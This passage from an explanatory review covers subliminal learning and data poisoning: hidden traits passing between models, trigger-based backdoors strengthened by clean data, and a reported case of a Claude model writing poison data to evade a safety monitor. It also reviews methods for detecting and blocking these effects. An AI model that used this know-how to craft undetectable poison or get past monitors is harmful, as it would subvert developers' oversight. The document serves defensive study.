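This case is harder for reviewers than the lists of numbers, because every example can be genuine and useful. The effect comes from which examples the attacker kept, so a reviewer would also need to know what the attacker left out. According to the lecture notes, such data probably amplifies tendencies the model already has rather than giving it entirely new information. If so, the same subset could be harmless for a model without those tendencies.

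An attacker who knows how the reviewers work can also write new data to get past them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a safety monitor but make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor, and the monitor resembled only one of several defences that Anthropic, Claude's developer, uses in practice. The researchers say the data could help improve future monitors, which assumes that a better monitor could find something wrong with it.

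### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Developers who check a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone and testing the result can be falsely reassured. Clarke and colleagues found that a batch with almost no effect by itself can have a strong effect once it is mixed with clean data.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, the teacher was the model Qwen3-8B with an instruction to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to users named Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered 72.0% of test questions in German when the user was named Michael, and none otherwise.

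The name works as a trigger, a feature of the input that switches the behaviour on. The table gives results from several experiments, all run with the trigger present.

| Poisoned data | Behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen | answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma | answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Outdated names of birds, Qwen | writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
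| Cheating on tasks, Qwen | gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits, small image classifier | mistakes other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the cheating experiment, the trigger was a system prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. Such prompts are meant to stop cheating from spreading to other situations. Without the prompt, the student's misalignment stayed close to that of the untrained model. The 15.7% rate is modest compared with the others in the table, and it is an average of the highest rate each run reached during training.

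In the image experiment, the poisoned examples were pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. Clarke and colleagues tested the network on pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the same patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the error rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled pictures of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the size of the dataset can't explain the increase.

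A reviewer would easily spot the mislabelled digits and the cheating. The outdated bird names are odd but harmless, and a reviewer would find nothing in the number lists. But for all of these datasets, a developer who tested the poisoned part separately would have greatly underestimated its effect.

Extra training steps don't explain the German result either. When Clarke and colleagues trained a student on the poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as they used with the largest mixture, it gave no German answers. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4.0% of the answers were in German.

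### Why the clean data helps

In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the lists don't show which of them goes with speaking German. Linking German to the task takes a smaller change to the model, because the number task affects much more of the input than a single name does. That link doesn't make the student speak German in an ordinary conversation, even with Michael. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, so the name is the only remaining explanation.

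Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, where the share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists associating the trait with the task and with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

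The model reproduces the general pattern but doesn't explain every result. For example, Gemma learned to answer in German without any clean data when there were 50,000 or more poisoned lists, which the formula doesn't predict.

These findings seem to contradict earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that subliminal learning almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait. The trigger probably explains the difference. If nothing separates the two kinds of data, clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all examples, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine versions. Diluting suspicious data can therefore make it safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the student can distinguish the two sources.

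### Shared models and matching prompts

Most of these effects depend on conditions that ordinary training may not meet. In the experiments with lists of numbers, the teacher and student usually have to start from the same model. In image classifiers, they need compatible output heads, and Li and colleagues showed that the effect passes through the hidden layers the heads share.

Blank and colleagues' results suggest why the signal rarely passes between different language models. Adding a trait's vector to a model helped it predict numbers written by a copy of itself with that trait, but adding OLMo's own vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen. The same trait apparently affects the two models' numbers in different ways.

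The limit isn't absolute. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a forum post, reports that positive sentiment toward subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin was transferred between model families through normal-looking text. Ordinary text can convey an opinion indirectly in far more ways than a list of numbers can, so part of this effect may come from meaning that the filters missed.

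The effect also depends heavily on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, then tested them with the same system prompt or a different one. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves, which was 8.9% without training.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
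|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student trained and tested as ChatGPT almost always mentioned wolves, but when the prompt called it Qwen, it hardly ever did. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. But this instability also makes the trait easier to miss, because someone who tested this student only as Qwen would conclude that it disliked wolves.

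Results also vary between runs. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) used a trained steering vector to strengthen the signal, but a topic could still transfer strongly with one random seed and not at all with another. The paper concludes that current methods don't produce strong and consistent transfer, but that subliminal learning remains a safety concern.

### Whether the effect is an artefact of LoRA

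Nief and colleagues also argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a cheap and common way of fine-tuning large models. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that the model uses

W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and the constant α scales the change. For a matrix with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, a rank of 8 means training about 57,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million.

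In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. With the Qwen prompt, 9.1% of answers mentioned wolves at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect vanished with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights directly. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA. If this held generally, large developers could avoid the problem by using full fine-tuning.

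But Nief and colleagues compared all the ranks at one learning rate, although the best learning rate depends on the rank. When the learning rate is tuned separately for each rank, low ranks work too and the peak disappears. High ranks and full fine-tuning still fail with 10,000 lists, mainly because they need more data. With 250,000 lists, Qwen students learned the trait at every LoRA rank tested, and full fine-tuning came close as the number of lists approached a million. Adding new lists helped more than repeating the same 10,000 many times.

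Clarke and colleagues' results also count against the objection that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. Their Gemma students learned to answer in German at every LoRA rank from 1 to 64 and with full fine-tuning, although the behaviour later disappeared in most of the full fine-tuning runs. Their image classifier didn't use LoRA. Calling the effect an artefact is therefore too strong, but LoRA does make it much easier to produce with a small dataset.

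The choice of optimiser seems to matter more. Blank and colleagues found that language models didn't learn the trait with plain gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every weight. A few weights with very large gradients dominated the training and masked the signal. Adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, prevented this. Clarke and colleagues got the same result with their German lists, though plain gradient descent did pass on the 19th-century persona. Developers normally train language models with adaptive optimisers, so the failures under plain gradient descent offer little protection.

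### Which real training pipelines meet the conditions

The clearest risk is training a model on the outputs of a closely related one. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use distillation to pass abilities from one generation of models to the next. If both generations start from the same base model, a bias in the older one could pass to the newer one through code or mathematical solutions that contain no sign of it.

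They also mention compressing large models into smaller ones. A smaller model can't have the same weights as a larger one, so the results for shared weights don't apply directly unless the developers made the small model by cutting down the large one. The results also don't apply directly when a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's unrelated model. In both cases, an attacker could still hide an effect by choosing which ordinary examples to include.

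Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers erratically is less of a threat, because the student won't show it reliably across situations. This is less reassuring about deliberate attacks than about accidents, since a backdoor needs to work only when its trigger appears.

Clarke and colleagues describe how a backdoor could also arise by accident. Some developers train several specialist models, in subjects such as programming and mathematics, and then train one student on all their outputs. If the programming specialist had an unwanted trait, its outputs would act as the poison, programming would be the trigger, and the other specialists' outputs would be the clean data. The student might then show the trait only when writing code, so tests on other subjects would miss it. Clarke and colleagues haven't tested such a pipeline. Their language-model experiments used two fairly small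 models and data they had poisoned on purpose.

They suggest removing anything that identifies the source of an example, such as a model's characteristic template or tag, before mixing data from several models. They have not tested this either, and it would be hard to apply when the identifying feature is the subject itself.

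## Checks on training data that do not rely on reading it

The effect of a training example depends on the network, so a check on training data has to involve the network. An auditor can measure how the network responds to the data before training, or train a trial copy and examine it. Developers can also keep records of where data came from, or change the network so that a hidden signal no longer works.

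Three examples from earlier sections are useful test cases for these checks: a noise-like distilled image, an unrelated picture with a learned label, and a list of numbers generated by a teacher model with a hidden preference. Most tests of them used language models, so the conclusions about the two kinds of image are largely inferences.

### Gradients before training

One small training step on an example changes the loss on a test item by about

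−η g · h,

where η is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss on the training example and h is the gradient on the test item. If the inner product is positive, the step lowers the loss on the test item. An auditor can compute this from the starting weights without training anything. Influence methods estimate the same kind of effect for the finished network. Both require someone to choose the test item, so they can estimate whether an example would make a model favour cats, but only if someone thinks of cats.

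An auditor who has the teacher's weights doesn't need a test item. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) proposed a score called coverage, which is the cosine similarity between the student's first update and the total change in the teacher's weights during its own training. In the four-pixel model of subliminal learning, the teacher's weights moved from zero to (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), and the student's first update was a positive multiple of the smudge (0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.6), so the coverage is 0.78. If the student's auxiliary weight had the opposite sign, the update would reverse and the coverage would be −0.78.

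Madl tested coverage on 54 kinds of noise, using the digit classifier that learns from auxiliary outputs on noise. With 25 of them, the student went on to classify more than 30% of real digits correctly. Coverage flagged all 25 at a threshold that falsely flagged 20% of the others. Gradient length did not work as a substitute, because very bright noise produced large updates but little learning.

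Madl also predicted the student's accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, with an average error of 5.9 percentage points. The student trained on high-frequency noise reached 82.5% accuracy, close to the 81.5% predicted from coverage, although Madl had expected it to learn little from that noise.

Hadley and Gultepe tried a similar check on number lists. They averaged the gradients of a language model's loss with respect to its internal features and compared the average with the steering vectors for different animals. The average gradient matched the right animal clearly in Gemma and weakly in Llama when the teacher was biased with a steering vector, but they found no useful signal in either model when the teacher was biased with a system prompt. They report no detection rate or false alarm rate, and say that they probably would not have identified the animals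 if they had not already had the right vectors.

### How the location of the signal limits a check

Coverage works on the digit classifier because the signal depends on the hidden layers that the teacher and student share. Madl found that coverage can fail in language models, where some preferences pass through the output layer instead.

A language model scores each token by taking the inner product of its internal features and that token's output vector. Suppose the vector for "eight" is (1, 0) and the vector for "seven" is (0.8, 0.6). If training on "eight" adds (1, 0) to the features, the score for "eight" rises by 1 and the score for "seven" rises by 0.8. A student can therefore learn to favour "seven" even if "seven" never counts towards its loss.

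In Madl's experiments, a student matched its teacher's probabilities for every token except the one the teacher favoured. The student's probability for that token still rose from about 0.007% to around 50%. When Madl removed the overlap between the token's output vector and those of its closest neighbours, the probability fell below 0.1%. Removing random directions had no such effect.

Independently trained models often have similar overlaps between tokens, so this signal doesn't depend on shared starting weights. In one comparison, switching to a student from a separate training run cut coverage by about three quarters, but the new student learned the preference slightly better. Low coverage is therefore not reliable evidence of safety.

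Across 50 preferences in each model, coverage separated strong from weak transfer well in Pythia but no better than chance in Qwen. At a 20% false alarm rate, it missed 70% of the strong transfers in Qwen. Even in Pythia, it measured something correlated with transfer rather than the cause of transfer.

Conditional behaviours are harder still to detect. Madl trained teachers to agree with users' false claims and left words such as "yes" and "wrong" out of the student's loss, but the student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Combining the student's hidden layers with the original output layer preserved this behaviour, while the reverse combination lost it. The signal was therefore in the hidden layers, but the coverage was only about 0.06 and too unreliable to set a threshold. The training prompts still contained factual claims, so this transfer is less surprising than learning from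 unrelated numbers.

### Predicting behaviour from average features

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict, without computing gradients, what a language model would learn from a dataset. They ran the model on the dataset before training it on that data, and averaged its internal features at the last token of each example. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's features while it answered questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

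The table shows the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each subject. The panda data were lists of numbers, and the other data were short, ordinary-looking answers.

| Subject | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the first two results fairly well, greatly underestimated the third and got the direction of the fourth wrong. It gave no false alarms on ordinary data, but the researchers ignored predicted changes below a threshold that varied with the model and task. The method did not predict that training on ordinary data would also cut the rate for New York City, to 0.8%.

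The prediction depends on how strongly the average is added. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each test and reported the best result. Elsewhere they describe the chosen strength as the highest that kept the answers coherent. An auditor who didn't know the right answer could follow the coherence rule, but couldn't pick out the most accurate prediction.

Their success with pandas is surprising because Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the animal in the average features of number lists. The two groups used different models and teachers, and Hadley and Gultepe first subtracted the features of ordinary number lists, so the results don't directly conflict. But they make it unclear how widely the method works.

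### Recovering the teacher's instructions

If a system prompt gave the teacher its preference, an auditor can search for the prompt instead of the preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* shows why this is possible in principle. Let s* be the teacher's prompt and s any other prompt. With enough data, the original model's average loss under s is

a constant + D(s*, s),

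where D measures how much the model's outputs under the two prompts differ. It is zero when the outputs are identical, so no other prompt can fit the data better than the teacher's own.

There are too many possible prompts to try them all. The paper's method, SALVE, first optimises a "soft prompt", 128 lists of numbers that stand in for the prompt's tokens. It then has the model put the soft prompt into words. The model generates many sentences, and SALVE keeps and extends those that best fit the data.

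On number lists from Qwen, SALVE recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also put soft prompts into words did so in 7, and seven other search methods did so in none. SALVE also recovered animals from data that had barely changed the student's preferences, so a student's failure to learn a trait doesn't prove that the data contains no trace of it.

SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe's gradient check worked only for steered teachers. An auditor might need both, because they can't tell from the data how the teacher acquired a trait.

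The method also worked on some datasets of ordinary answers selected to promote flattery or misalignment. To score each recovered prompt, one language model used it to make guesses about how training would change a student, and another judged whether any guess was right. Prompts from randomly selected data almost always scored near zero, so false alarms were rare. Scores for the harmful data varied a lot. With the flattery data, some prompts recovered using OLMo models got a perfect score, while one recovered using Qwen scored zero.

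### Comparing several datasets from one teacher

Egan and colleagues look for a hidden trait in the weights of student models trained as a test. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets that the same teacher model produced for different tasks. It trains a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and records how the weights change. Skills should vary from task to task, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear to about the same extent in every copy's weight changes.

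Suppose four updates contain 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 units of a trait, and 2, 2, 6 and 6 units of a skill. The average update contains four times as much skill as trait, but the variance is 0.01 for the trait and 4 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

For real weights, the estimated direction is proportional to

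S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average update and S is the matrix of variances and covariances between updates. Egan and colleagues prove that this finds the trait if it is much more consistent than any skill and doesn't vary together with the skills.

STIFLE was tested on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animal preferences and ten tasks, including number lists, code, mathematics and news summaries. For each task, it estimated the trait's direction from the other nine tasks and removed it from the update of the student trained on the held-out task. This suppressed the preference without harming performance on the tasks that could be scored.

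To identify an unknown trait, an auditor can instead exaggerate the direction until it affects unrelated answers. In Egan and colleagues' examples, the student then mentioned the animal even when the question had nothing to do with animals. Exaggerating the direction too much produced nonsense.

STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so getting a direction isn't evidence of a problem. The paper doesn't report how often people would mistake an ordinary skill for a trait. It also didn't test backdoors, and it used the same trait-inducing prompt for every task, which made the trait consistent by design.

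### Trial training

The most direct check is to train a copy of the network on the data and test that copy. The copy has to train on the final mixture, since Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can greatly strengthen a poison that seems harmless by itself. The tests also have to cover more than the suspected trait, because Zhao and Zhong found that a related trait can change more than the suspected one.

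Madl tested a way to find an unexpected preference for a single token. The auditor compares the trial student with 30 students trained without a hidden trait and looks for the token with the most unusual rise in probability. In a test on 60 students with hidden preferences, the scan almost always ranked them above students without one, with a false alarm rate of 6.7%. It worked even when the favoured token's probability was only about 0.02%. Leaving a token out of the training loss doesn't hide the preference, because the token's probability is still higher in the finished student.

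The same scan showed that the student that agreed with false claims was unusual. But suppressing the tokens the scan flagged left the behaviour unchanged, because no single token was responsible.

Backdoors are even harder to find by testing. Madl trained a student to refuse certain harmless requests unless a secret trigger was present, then searched for a soft prompt that would make it comply without the trigger. Early in the search, the backdoored Gemma student looked safer than the students without the backdoor, because it complied 31% of the time, compared with their average of 78%.

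A trial is also weak evidence about other training procedures. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Llama students learned almost nothing from number lists under the usual procedure, but they learned their teacher's preferences when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt or trained only the table that turns input tokens into numbers.

### Records of which model produced the data

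Madl concludes that developers should control which teachers they use and how they train students on the teachers' outputs, because checks on the finished student can miss conditional behaviours. That control requires records of where each example came from. A useful record would list the model that wrote the example, its base model and any system prompt or steering vector. For data selected from a larger collection, it would also have to include the selection rule.

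A developer could use such records to see whether a teacher and student share a base model, or to identify all the data from a teacher that later turns out to have a harmful trait. But the records can't reveal a trait that nobody has found in the teacher, and an attacker could falsify them. Madl didn't measure how well such records would work.

### Changes that block the signal

A new initialisation can stop the digit classifier from learning through auxiliary outputs, though Brockers and colleagues showed that changing only its hidden layers may not be enough. In language models, changing the base model usually weakens the effect of number lists, but single-token preferences still passed to the student in Madl's experiments. A student built from RedPajama, which had been trained entirely separately, gave the favoured token an average probability of 58%, compared with 53% for a student that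 shared the teacher's base model.

Lower numerical precision also gives only partial protection. Storing all weights in a 16-bit format during training cut the favoured token's probability from 51% to 4% in Pythia and from 79% to 16% in Qwen. Computing in 16 bits while keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, which is common practice, gave no protection. 16-bit storage also did little to stop students from learning to agree with false claims, and Hadley and Gultepe's students learned animal preferences in 16-bit training.

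Removing the overlap between output vectors before training blocked single-token preferences almost without harming the model, but the developer has to know which token to protect. Madl tried reducing the overlaps for all tokens at once, but this ruined the model before it removed the preference.

Other precautions may do harm. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, but judging by the title of *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), it can strengthen the effect of a faint signal.

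### The three test cases

The table compares what each check would probably find. "Inferred" means the answer follows from how the method works rather than from a direct test.

| Check | Noise-like distilled image | Unrelated picture with a learned label | Number list from a teacher with a hidden trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | inferred: yes, with the right weights and test images | inferred: yes, with test images from the target task | tested: only for steered teachers, and weakly in Llama |
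| Average features | inferred: no | inferred: no | tested: yes for pandas |
| SALVE | not applicable | not applicable | tested: usually for prompted teachers |
| STIFLE | not applicable | not applicable | tested: yes, with data from other tasks |
| Trial training | tested: yes, on the target task | tested: yes, on the target task | tested: yes, if the student learns the trait and the tests cover it |
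| Records of origin | inferred: yes, if accurate | inferred: yes, if accurate | inferred: identifies the teacher but not the trait |

A gradient check on distilled images needs the weights that the images were made for. In the four-pixel example of distillation, one training step on the image (0.2, 0.5, −1.6, −0.7) cuts the total squared loss on the two diagonals from 0.73 to zero if it starts from the intended weights, but only from 1 to 0.90 if it starts from zero weights. An auditor with the wrong weights could therefore dismiss the image as noise. If the images were made for a sequence of steps, the auditor also has to follow that sequence.

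When an English letter is labelled as a Japanese character, the choice of test images matters most, because testing the network only on English would miss what it had learned about Japanese. Checking average features would not help. An image classifier computes features from the picture, not the label, so the check would give the same result whether the network learned English, Japanese or nothing from the label.

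SALVE needs a network that can follow written instructions. STIFLE needs several datasets from one teacher, whereas an optimiser makes distilled images and learned labels directly from real data. STIFLE might work on several sets of unrelated images labelled by the same classifier, but Egan and colleagues tested it only on language models.

Changing the network's starting weights, as a blocking measure, greatly weakens images distilled for one known network. It does little against learned labels, which Bohdal and colleagues optimised to work with many sets of starting weights.

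### Cost and explanation

Computing a gradient for every example takes about as much computation as one pass of training, and storing the gradients can be a bigger obstacle. Egan and colleagues' trial students had about 20 million trainable weights each. At four bytes per number, the gradients for 10,000 examples would fill about 800 gigabytes, and those for a million examples would fill 80 terabytes. Averaging the gradients avoids storing them all but makes it impossible to tell which examples are responsible. Retraining without each example in turn is practical for 100 distilled images, but not for a million photographs.

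Using average features takes much less computation. Wang, Xu and colleagues' predictions took 10% to 27% of the computing time needed to train the model, and as few as four examples were enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would rise. But every example in that dataset came from the biased teacher, and they didn't test mixtures of biased and ordinary data, which would be harder to check.

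STIFLE requires a separate training run for each dataset, and Madl's token scan requires dozens of trait-free students for comparison. Both are practical for small adapters, but would take a lot of compute if each run had to repeat the full training of a large model.

Finding an effect is also easier than explaining it. High coverage indicates that a student will move towards its teacher, but not what the teacher has learned. Even SALVE's written prompts can be misleading. One prompt that it recovered from the flattery data included a promise never to say anything negative about people and a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". The promise described the hidden trait, but the model apparently made up the remark about carbs.
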